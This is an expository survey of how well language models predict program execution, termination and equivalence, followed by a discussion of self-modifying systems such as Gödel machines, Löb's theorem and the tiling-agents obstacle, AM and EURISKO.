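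Ordinary training text contains a lot of code but very few records of what the code did. To address this, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, trained a "code world model" on execution traces as well as code. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line. For the factorial program, a record would show x = 3 and y = 1, then the line `y = y * x`, then the new state, with y = 3 and a placeholder for the unchanged x. The function-level records leave out global variables and effects outside the program, so they cover only the simplest part of a program's state.

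The finished 32-billion-weight model correctly predicted 94.3% of CRUXEval's outputs. To find out what the traces contributed, the team also trained 8-billion-weight models with and without them. Chen and colleagues report that adding the traces raised output prediction accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real issues in Python projects, the score went from 18.6% to 18.4% after further training.

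So a model can become much better at predicting what code does without becoming better at repairing it. The CWM team had expected that knowing what code does would also help a model write it. One comparison of small models is weak evidence that it never will. Agents that repair software can run the tests as they go, and they often fail for reasons unrelated to tracing, such as looking in the wrong file.

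### Predicting a single run

CRUXEval's functions are short, and the best models have little room left to improve on them. Chen and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. It has 400 cases with four questions each, and the models answer without tools or any way to run code. One case is a loop that reads a string of zeros and ones. Slightly shortened and with new names, it is:

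```
a = b = total = 0
for ch in text:
    if ch == "0":  a, b = 1, a + b
    else:          a, b = b, a + 1
    total = total + b
print(total)
```

In the first question, the text is 00110. The total goes 0, 1, 3, 5, 9, and the program prints 9. In the second, the text is 01 repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251,502. The third and fourth questions use the same long text and ask for the values of several variables at a checkpoint, which is partway through the loop in the third and just after the loop in the fourth. After 501 passes, for example, the total is 63,250 and b is 500.

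A model can answer the long questions without simulating every pass. After each "01", the total is 2, 6, 12 and so on, or k(k + 1) after k pairs, so 501 pairs give 501 × 502 = 251,502. The checkpoint at 501 passes comes after 250 pairs and one more 0, which adds 500, so the total is 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model found this pattern, recognised the contest problem or simulated the loop.

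Chen and colleagues tested four models in seven settings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among those the models completed:

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
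| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest differences are between reasoning settings of the same model. With reasoning turned up, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% of all questions correctly, against 25.2% at its minimal setting. DeepSeek's overall score rose from 8.6% to 63.8%. Without reasoning, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never gave the right state at a checkpoint. These results are consistent with models needing written steps to follow a long run, but a reasoning model can also use the extra text to look for patterns or check its work. The "high" setting also means something different at each company.

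Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the fall from 93% to 77% to the longer run, because a new input changes other things as well. It can send execution down different branches and produce larger numbers and longer answers. In the Python comparisons, which used the same source code for both inputs, the longer input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. This is good evidence that the chosen long inputs were harder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. When the team adjusted for question type, model and set of programs, neither the length of the trace nor the largest state during the run was clearly related to error.

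Unlike the other questions, the questions about state also add checkpoint code to the program, require a special answer format, and count the whole answer as wrong if one variable is wrong. A model could therefore track each variable equally well and still score lower when it has to report three.

The hardest part of the test by far used a single routine from the Python library NetworkX, run on 30 different inputs. The routine finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly and none of the 60 about state. The other six settings got all 120 wrong. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result shows that a model can score 93% on contest programs and still fail almost completely on other code.

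A small pilot tested whether invariants, which make many proofs possible, would help GPT-5.6 Sol. On 12 difficult programs, the researchers gave the model a checked fact about the loop, such as a rule for how a value grows. It answered 26 of 36 questions correctly with the invariant and 24 without it. When it had to show its reasoning, it answered 24 correctly in both cases. The pilot included too few programs to establish whether invariants help.

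### Changing the rules of the language

A model trained on millions of Python programs may predict what a new one does from familiarity. One way to detect this is to change what the symbols mean. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a program along with the grammar and formal rules of its small C-like language. The models had to decide whether the program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke, but they didn't have to predict any output.

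The team started with 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were a `break` outside any loop, a `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero, a modulo by zero, and an undeclared variable. It then tested the models under the usual rules and two altered sets. In one, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that + meant subtraction and * meant division. In the other, new symbols replaced the operators and keywords.

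The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of the strongest models, with the rules written in one of the two notations the team tried. The team told the Qwen model to write out its reasoning, which the DeepSeek model does by default. The human-written programs had a median length of 19 lines, and the generated ones had a median of 786 lines.

| Model | Programs | Usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
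|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | written by people | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | generated | 89 | 58 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | written by people | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | generated | 73 | 48 | 24 |

On the short programs, the DeepSeek model lost only one point with new symbols but 22 points with swapped ones. It could apply the rules it was given to unfamiliar symbols, but did worse when the symbols had a familiar meaning that was now wrong. Under the swapped rules, a division by zero looks like `3045 * 0`, which causes no error in any ordinary language. Divisions by zero make up a sixth of the programs, so a model that ignored the swap but made no other mistakes would score about 83%. Scores of 77% and 81% are therefore roughly what to expect from models that mostly kept reading the operators as usual.

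Most other models did worse with the new symbols than with the swapped ones. On the programs written by people, the median loss was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped operators. Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what they learned in training instead of consistently applying the given rules. They tested only open models with up to 32 billion weights, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better. The result still matters for code that defines its own conventions. A program can give + a new meaning or replace a built-in function, and a prediction based on the usual meaning will then be wrong in the same systematic way.

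### Looking for program state inside the network

A model that predicts a value correctly may have tracked that value internally or found the answer by another route. Researchers try to tell these apart with a probe, a simple predictor that they train on the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. The 2026 paper *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* treats a simple probe's success at recovering a value as evidence that the network encodes that value in an easily accessible form.

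The clearest positive result comes from a small artificial setting. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that Jin and Rinard trained a network in 2024 on programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. Their probes recovered both a program's current state and its future states. The 2026 paper reports that models trained as coding agents also encode representations of programs, although their training didn't require it.

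The evidence that language models compute the values of variables in ordinary Python code is weaker. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes probes for the final value of a variable in four code models. Three of the four probes were about three times as accurate as a random guess among all the values in the vocabulary. But a random guess among only the values that appear in the program would be right about 31% of the time, and none of the probes clearly beat that. If a program contains the numbers 3, 5 and 8, a probe may only be detecting their presence, and the network may not have computed which one is the variable's final value.

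A probe can find the right value even if the model doesn't use it. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that an outside predictor may be able to read a value that the model's own remaining layers can't decode. Researchers can test whether the network uses what the probe reads by inserting wrong contents into the network, which should harm the answer if it does. In the study of four code models, inserting wrong contents harmed the answer in all 18 runs on artificial tasks, but the check failed on executed Python for every model.

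A network may still represent something coarser than exact values, such as the role a variable plays. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) studies these roles, which include stepping through a sequence, accumulating a sum and keeping the best candidate so far. In the loop over zeros and ones, `total` accumulates a sum, as its name and the line that updates it both show. Information about the role can help a model write or explain the code, but to work out that the total is 63,250 after 501 passes, the model has to follow the run or find the formula.

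### What running the code settles

When an agent has an interpreter, the input is known, and the run is short and safe, running the program is better than predicting its output. Python prints 251,502 almost immediately, while even the best setting in Chen's test got 23% of the longer outputs wrong. Models' scores without tools therefore matter mainly when a model only reads the code, as in many reviews.

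But running a program shows what it does for only one input. Running the summing loop alongside its replacement, `n*(n + 1)/2`, exposes the replacement's overflow only if someone tries a large enough n.

A reasoner therefore has to know which inputs are worth trying. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a pair of tasks. The model first predicts which lines a program executes on a given input, then changes the input so that execution reaches a branch it had missed. In the earlier function, which fails only when x = 2y and x > y + 10, the input x = 4, y = 2 meets only the first condition. To reach the failure, the model has to keep x equal to 2y and make y greater than 10.

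Hasanov and colleagues gave 445 such pairs of tasks to 13 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Success at one task didn't reliably mean success at both, and larger models and models trained for reasoning didn't always do better.

The second task suits a model paired with an interpreter. The model generates an input, and the interpreter runs the program on it to check whether the input is correct. A wrong input does little harm if the run is isolated. This works when the answer is an example that a run can check, such as an input that makes the program fail. If the model generates a hundred inputs and none of them makes the program fail, the program may still fail on another.

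### Predicting whether a program always stops

A model that claims a program stops on every input is making a prediction about all of the program's runs. The largest test of such claims is *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026). It uses 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. About two thirds of the programs always stop, and the rest can run forever on some input. Models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a witness, which is a graph of a path through the program with a cycle that execution can repeat forever. A verification tool then checked the witness.

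The competition's scoring punishes errors heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | -16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | -32 |

If p is the probability that a program stops, answering "terminates" earns 2p - 32(1 - p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same, provided that the witness is valid. A model that is 90% sure should answer "unknown".

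GPT-5's single answers had an F1 score of 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for programs that don't, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close behind with 0.98 and 0.96. For the competition score, the researchers drew ten answers per program and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. With this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude 3,448, which would have placed them second and third among the competition's tools. The rule helped the open model Qwen3-32B more, raising its score from 225 points to 2,895 by reducing the penalties for wrong guesses. The ranking is approximate because none of the models was an official entry and they ran on different hardware from the tools.

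GPT-5 supplied a valid witness for only 41.4% of the programs that it correctly said could run forever, and Claude did so for 40.7% of its own. GPT-5's rejected graphs had no formatting errors, but the verification tool didn't accept them as descriptions of an infinite run. In those cases a user with only the model's output had no checked reason to believe the verdict, even though it was right. The models didn't have to prove their "terminates" verdicts.

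Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of evidence, the exact condition on the inputs that makes a program run forever. For example, a loop that subtracts y from x as long as x is positive, where y is never negative, runs forever exactly when x > 0 and y = 0. The team worked out such conditions by hand for 40 short programs and used a solver to check whether the model's condition was logically equivalent to theirs. Claude gave the exact condition on the first attempt 87% of the time, and a valid graph 80% of the time. On 40 further programs with products and squares in their conditions, it gave the exact condition 76.7% of the time. The models can thus often identify why a short program runs forever, and the low rate for the full set comes largely from harder programs. Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads.

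High scores here don't conflict with Turing's theorem, which rules out a method that is right about every program. The competition's programs all have known answers, so the set contains nothing like Antihydra. The programs are also public, and some may have been in a model's training data along with their answers. The researchers argue that memory is an unlikely explanation for the scores, because renaming functions and variables made no difference and the exact conditions for running forever had not been available online in that form. The second reason is stronger, but it covers only short programs. The first is weaker because a model could recognise a familiar program under new names. A fall in accuracy with program length is compatible with partial memory as well as with reasoning. Programs written after a model's training would be a better test, and Sultan and colleagues call for more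 realistic ones.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and got no feedback from the tool that checked their witnesses, so 41% is probably too low an estimate for a system built in late 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 needed such feedback for most of its Verus proofs, and non-termination witnesses are also well suited to it because a tool can check each one in under a second. This feedback improves the evidence a model can supply, but it doesn't help with a bare verdict of "terminates", which no one can check without a proof.

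### Comparing two programs

To judge a rewrite, a model has to decide whether two programs always behave alike. The best models now do this almost perfectly for small mechanical edits. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied one to five edits to each of 418 short Python programs. Some edits, such as renaming a variable or adding a block that never executes, preserve behaviour. Others, such as turning + into - or < into >, change it. The open model Qwen3-235B judged 99.69% of 4,500 pairs correctly when it wrote out its reasoning.

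Written steps again made a large difference. Without them or a worked example, the same model's accuracy fell from 98.33% with one edit to 79.33% with five. Its accuracy at naming the edit that changed the behaviour fell from 93.78% to 18.22%. With written steps, it still named the right edit in 91.33% of the pairs with five edits.

A model can also answer yes or no correctly while understanding the change poorly. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.71% of the pairs correctly but named the responsible edit in only 54.44% of the pairs that differed. GPT-OSS-120B reconstructed the whole sequence of edits for 39.27% of the pairs, the highest rate of any model, and no model exceeded 1.11% when there were five edits. Reconstruction partly tests the ability to compare two texts and keep the edits in order, so these low scores are weaker evidence about how well models understand semantics than the failures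 to name the responsible edit.

The near-perfect scores depend on the kind of pair. Every pair in SCRBench that differs contains one of four known changes, which a model can look for. Two people's solutions to the same problem may use different algorithms and share hardly any lines. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such pairs, using contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. It counted two solutions as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, so an untested difference could make a few labels wrong.

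OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97% on a set of mechanical edits. On independently written solutions in the same language, it recognised 80% to 84% of the equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of the pairs in which one solution was faulty. Its answers to the same question also varied between runs. o4-mini is no longer a leading model, but its lower scores on independently written solutions are a reason to doubt that a high score on mechanical edits predicts performance on real rewrites.

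Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that a model barely compares the programs. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Mistral-7B labelled all the equivalent pairs and about 98% of the differing pairs as equivalent. GPT-4.1-nano had the opposite bias in SCRBench, where it recognised 99.33% of the differing pairs but only 11.64% of the equivalent ones. On a balanced test, both models score a little over 50%. If used to check rewrites, Mistral-7B would approve almost any change, including harmful ones, and GPT-4.1-nano would reject nearly all harmless changes.

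## Self-edits that require a proof: Gödel machines and self-trust

A self-edit is a change that a system makes to its own code or instructions. A system that chose its self-edits with a checker as lax as Mistral-7B could easily ruin itself. Better checkers exist, but a short argument suggests that none can be good enough:

1. To choose a self-edit on its merits, a system must find out what the edited version will do.
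2. That is a semantic question.
3. By Rice's theorem, no general method answers such questions correctly for every program.
4. The system will therefore miss some good edits or accept some bad ones.

Step 1 is more than the system needs to do. It only has to find out whether the new version is better than the old one, which can be much easier than predicting what either will do. If an edit halves the running time of a subroutine and leaves its results unchanged, a system can approve it without knowing what those results will be. The system could also settle for running both versions on 200 sample tasks and keeping the one that does better, though the samples may be unlike the tasks it gets later.

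Step 2 is true of most edits worth making, though not of purely syntactic ones such as renaming a variable.

Step 3 is a theorem about methods that must handle every program, but a system that writes its own edits can choose which ones to consider. It could make only changes that follow behaviour-preserving rules, as an optimising compiler does, or write each edit together with a proof that it is an improvement. Human programmers do something similar. They write a sorting program in a way that gives them a reason to believe it sorts, rather than picking programs at random and checking each one.

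So step 4 follows for a system that has to judge every possible edit, but the theorem doesn't show how much the errors matter. A system that accepts only edits with proofs misses good edits but accepts no bad ones, provided that its axioms are true and its definition of "good" is what its designers wanted. Missing good edits may do little harm. If the system misses 999 out of every 1,000 good edits but finds one a day, it still improves every day. Its progress depends on how many useful edits have proofs that it can find.

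### A machine that proves before it switches

The design in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) follows this rule strictly. A Gödel machine's software starts with two parts that share the computer's time. One is an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and need not perform well. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The replacement can overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

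"Worthwhile" refers to a utility function that the designers supply. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect from now until its last time step T:

```
u = expected value of  r(now) + r(now + 1) + ... + r(T)
```

The proofs start from axioms stored in the machine:

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 at each step unless there is a jump |
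| Rewards and costs | The total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11 |
| Environment | The inputs follow one of a given set of probability distributions |
| Arithmetic and probability | The standard rules |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory were 010 at the start |
| Utility | The formula for u |

The axioms about the initial state describe the machine's software, including the axioms themselves. This isn't circular, because a program can contain the means to print its own text, as a quine does.

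With these axioms in place, the machine works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs a short program called a proof technique, which writes a proof line by line. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record what part of the memory contains at that moment. It has no other way to add a line, so every line is a theorem.
2. The proof technique also writes a candidate replacement program.
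3. It then asks for a check of whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. For some time t, a target theorem states that u is higher if the machine switches to this candidate at time t than if it carries on with its present software.
4. If the last line is a target theorem and enough time remains before t, the machine commits to the switch, waits until t has passed and hands control to the candidate.

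The instruction that records memory lets the machine use observed facts in its proofs. Schmidhuber points out that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find its output, and the machine can then use that output as a line in a proof.

The searcher has to divide its time among infinitely many proof techniques. It gives each one a probability P, which is smaller for longer techniques, and works in phases. In phase i, a technique may run for up to 2^i × P steps, so one with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 1,024 in phase 13. The search takes about 1/P times as long as running the right technique from the start, where P is that technique's probability. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, so Schmidhuber calls the search optimal up to a constant.

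The constant can be enormous. If P halves with every bit, a technique of 100 bits gets its first step in phase 100, which has a budget of 2^100 steps. A computer running a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to use up that budget, and 100 bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text. A Gödel machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but it must first use its existing searcher to find a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

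### The sense in which a switch is optimal

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left and earns one unit of reward every 10 steps. It finds a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install and then earns one unit every 5 steps. If no other change were possible, switching would earn 199,800 units and carrying on would earn 100,000.

But if the machine carries on, it also keeps searching. Suppose the present searcher would find a second rewrite at step 500,000 that earns one unit at every step and takes no time to install. Carrying on is then worth 50,000 + 500,000 = 550,000. If the first rewrite deletes the proof searcher, it earns only 199,800, so the target theorem is false and the machine can't prove it from true axioms. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher and leads to the same second rewrite at the same time, it earns 99,800 + 500,000 = 599,800, and the target theorem is true.

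A machine that switches has therefore proved that switching now is better than waiting for whatever its searcher would have found later. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal. The proof must also account for the new version's later self-edits, since those affect the reward too. The machine can change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to its current one.

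A program that is "globally optimal" in this sense may still be much worse than another whose value the axioms can't establish, or whose proof the searcher would never reach. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the hardware has a fault that the axioms omit, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a switch that destroys it. Schmidhuber suggests probabilistic axioms for hardware that makes errors, but those must also be accurate.

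Schmidhuber's answer to Rice's theorem is that the machine ignores improvements whose value it can't prove, and that people couldn't do much with them either. He is right about the machine, but his claim about people is doubtful, because engineers regularly improve software by testing changes they can't prove will help.

### Why useful proofs are out of reach

Some target theorems are easy to prove. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial software prepares for a very long time before acting, while the environment gives the highest reward for repeatedly pressing a lever. With simple axioms, a short proof shows that it is better to stop preparing and start pressing. Schmidhuber also expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. If it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30, an agent may be able to prove, without working out the best route, that it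 should leave now. For such cases he offers a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that the switch be no worse than carrying on.

Even the shopping trip needs axioms about shops, streets and hunger, and real environments are far harder to describe. Ten years after the design appeared, building a Gödel machine was still "ongoing work", according to *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Steunebrink was a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group and was collaborating with MIRI. No full implementation appears to have made a useful self-edit yet. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 accepts edits that do well in tests rather than requiring a proof.

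In notes on Schmidhuber's paper, Zhang calls the proof searcher the crucially hard component. Language models have since made proofs much easier to produce, but each theorem that Claude Opus 5.5 proved about VeriContest's Rust programs compared code with a given specification. A target theorem compares two possible futures of the whole machine. For a coding agent built around a language model, its truth would depend on which tasks users will bring and how billions of weights will respond to text that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can write axioms that are both true and strong enough to settle such a theorem.

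Proofs about parts of the machine are more realistic. A model could prove that a faster subroutine returns the same results as the old one. Schmidhuber argues that it may then be easy to prove that the faster subroutine raises utility. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the utility of either version.

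### Löb's theorem

Even with good axioms and a fast searcher, the machine would face a problem in replacing itself with a version that also acts on proofs. To approve the new version in general, it would have to show that whatever the new version proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that makes this impossible in the most natural case, where both versions use the same axioms.

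Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

```
If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.
```

Take φ to be Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open. "If T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" looks like a harmless expression of confidence in T. But T can prove that sentence only if it can prove the conjecture itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* draws the general lesson that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already has the answer. (*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes a less strict kind of reasoning, discussed below.)

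If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to "T never proves 0 = 1", or "T is consistent". T doesn't prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, built the same way as a quine. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
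2. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a computation that T can describe. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Combined with the assumption □φ → φ, this means that T proves □ψ → φ.
4. By step 1, that sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T can check this proof too, so it proves □ψ. By step 3, it then proves φ.

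### A successor that is just as safe

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied the theorem to agents that build successors. They wanted an agent that would approve a very similar agent, which would approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward setup fails, and called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

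A small example shows where it comes from. A controller, A, fills a tank that has room for 50 litres. When a request for n litres arrives, A searches for a proof in T that n ≤ 50, and pours only if it finds one. A could replace itself with B, which uses the same rule and axioms but searches faster. Neither search limits the length of proofs. Before switching, A must find a proof in T that B will never make the tank overflow.

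A can read B's code, and so can prove that B pours 60 litres only if T proves 60 ≤ 50. T also proves that 60 is greater than 50, so T would be inconsistent if it proved 60 ≤ 50 as well. To rule that out, A needs a proof in T that T is consistent, and no such proof exists unless T is inconsistent. A therefore can't approve B, although B is exactly as safe as A.

Now suppose B compares n with 50 directly and pours if n is no larger. A can prove from the code that B never pours more than 50 litres, because B decides by an ordinary computation that A can analyse. The obstacle arises when A delegates future decisions to proofs that it hasn't seen.

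Limiting the length of B's proofs would let A examine all of them in principle, but not in practice, because with 50 different symbols there are 50^100 strings of only 100 symbols. Löb's theorem also has a version for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses it to analyse programs that read each other's code before playing a game. One program, DupocBot(k), cooperates if it finds a proof within the limit k that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if its own search succeeds. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, both searches succeed once k is large enough, so both programs cooperate, even though the reasoning looks circular. Here the theorem leads to a good outcome for programs that always finish.

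### When the old and new versions can be compared

A Gödel machine has to prove only that switching to its successor is better than carrying on, not that the successor is safe or that all its future proofs will be right. Suppose an edit speeds up a subroutine but leaves the axioms, the proof checker and all later decisions the same. If a later proof leads to a mistake, it leads to the same mistake in both versions, so the machine can compare them without proving that T is consistent. A single concrete edit that leaves the checker unchanged therefore need not run into the Löbian obstacle.

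The comparison gets harder if the edit affects which proofs the machine finds or when it finds them. The two versions may then make different self-edits later, and the machine must work out which edits will do more good. In the example with 599,800 units of reward, both versions found the same second rewrite. Without that assumption, the target theorem would have been much harder to prove.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a simpler agent, which has a fixed fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the fallback is to keep making decisions by proof, the agent is essentially a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares expect it to be very difficult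 for such a machine ever to prove its target theorem.

Their own agent runs into the obstacle when it tries to create a successor of the same design. The successor will take either its fallback action or an action it has proved to be at least as good. People find this a convincing reason to approve the successor because they believe that what it proves is true. The agent can't reason the same way without assuming □φ → φ for every statement φ about the successor's actions.

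### The button that nobody presses

If the designers add the missing assumption as an axiom, the system can prove that any edit is an improvement. A set of axioms can include the statement "whatever these axioms prove is true", but by Löb's theorem such a set proves everything.

Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the harm this can do. An agent wants a button to get pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and decide again at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox.

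An agent that uses ZFC, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't show that its successor's proofs will be right, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. A good solution to the obstacle has to let an agent approve safe successors without letting it put off acting forever.

### Ways round the obstacle

One way is to use axioms of decreasing strength. Let T0 be ZFC. Let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 be T1 plus the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 includes the assumption that whatever T6 proves is true. But each rewrite weakens the axioms, and after seven rewrites the agent reaches T0 and can't approve any more this way.

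Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of sets of axioms, in which each set can prove that statements of a particular form are true if the next set proves them. An agent can then approve successors indefinitely, but only using statements of that form, such as "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". For any one t, a computation can check the claim if the environment is computable. "The button gets pressed at some time" doesn't have this form, because no fixed amount of waiting can refute it. The restriction allows many safety claims but excludes the kind of claim that caused the procrastination. It also allows claims about total reward if later rewards count for less and less, since the agent can then limit how much the rewards after time t could add to the total.

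Another approach is to give the successor less power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the new agent should only prove theorems and leave all actions to the original. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The tank controller could adopt B's faster search, for example, but keep its own checker and keep control of the valve. The drawback is that part of the system never improves and the successor can't act on its own.

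Another option is to change the logic. Step 2 of the proof of Löb's theorem relies on T being able to prove that it has proved something. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops the corresponding principle for knowledge. Its agents know only true things, but they don't always know that they know them, so Löb's theorem no longer follows. This may suit people better than it suits a machine that acts on written proofs, because the machine can always check a proof it has found, and for proofs in ordinary arithmetic the principle holds automatically.

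Probabilistic reasoning may also offer a way out. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers an estimator that revises its beliefs when it sees heuristic arguments. If the estimator trusted itself, it would change its estimate on evidence that a good argument exists, even before anyone found the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, but in 2022 nobody had a clear enough picture of such an estimator to test the idea. Replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier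 probabilistic system, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

A system can also give up proof and rely on evidence, as people do when they trust their own future reasoning. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a mistake would be and how many self-edits the system makes, because small risks add up over many edits, as they do over the steps of a long trace. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use some form of logic whenever they need very high confidence in a precise property of a successor's code. The agent then has to reason about a successor that may be more capable and whose individual decisions it can't predict. They returned to this problem in a paper on "Vingean reflection", announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

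## Early programs that edited their own rules: AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat built two programs at Stanford that edited Lisp code. AM (1976) changed short definitions of mathematical concepts, and its successor EURISKO also changed its own rules. Both tried out the result of each edit and kept it if their rules rated it interesting, without trying to prove that the edit was good.

### Concepts as short Lisp functions

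AM starts with 115 concepts, such as sets, union and equality, and 250 rules of thumb called heuristics (Lenat, 1976, *AM*). Each concept has about 25 slots for information such as examples, generalisations and a numerical worth, and most of the slots start empty. All AM does is choose a slot and fill it in, which sometimes creates a new concept.

One slot contains the concept's definition, a short Lisp function that returns true for examples of the concept and false for everything else. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, published in 1983, gives the definition of a set whose members are all sets. In present-day notation it is roughly:

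```
(lambda (s) (and (set? s) (every set? s)))
```

To generalise this, AM could replace `set?` with `list?` in both places, as McCarthy's `subst` would. It then treated the new function as the definition of a related concept and later searched for examples of it. Here the edit defines lists of lists, a meaningful concept.

A more important edit turned a test for equality into a test for equal length. This function checks whether two lists have the same items in the same order:

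```
same(x, y):
    if x or y is empty:  return true if both are empty, otherwise false
    return first(x) = first(y)  and  same(rest(x), rest(y))
```

Given (A B C) and (A D C), the list-equality test compares A with A, then B with D, and returns false. Deleting `first(x) = first(y) and` leaves a function that drops one item from each list until a list runs out, and returns true if both run out together. It returns true for these two lists because both have three items. The deletion only removes a condition, so every pair that passed the old test also passes the new one.

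Almost none of the pairs AM tried were equal, so its rules called for a weaker test. Lenat's thesis says AM started from equality of sets, while Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) says it started from equality of lists. Both report that the weaker test was for equal length.

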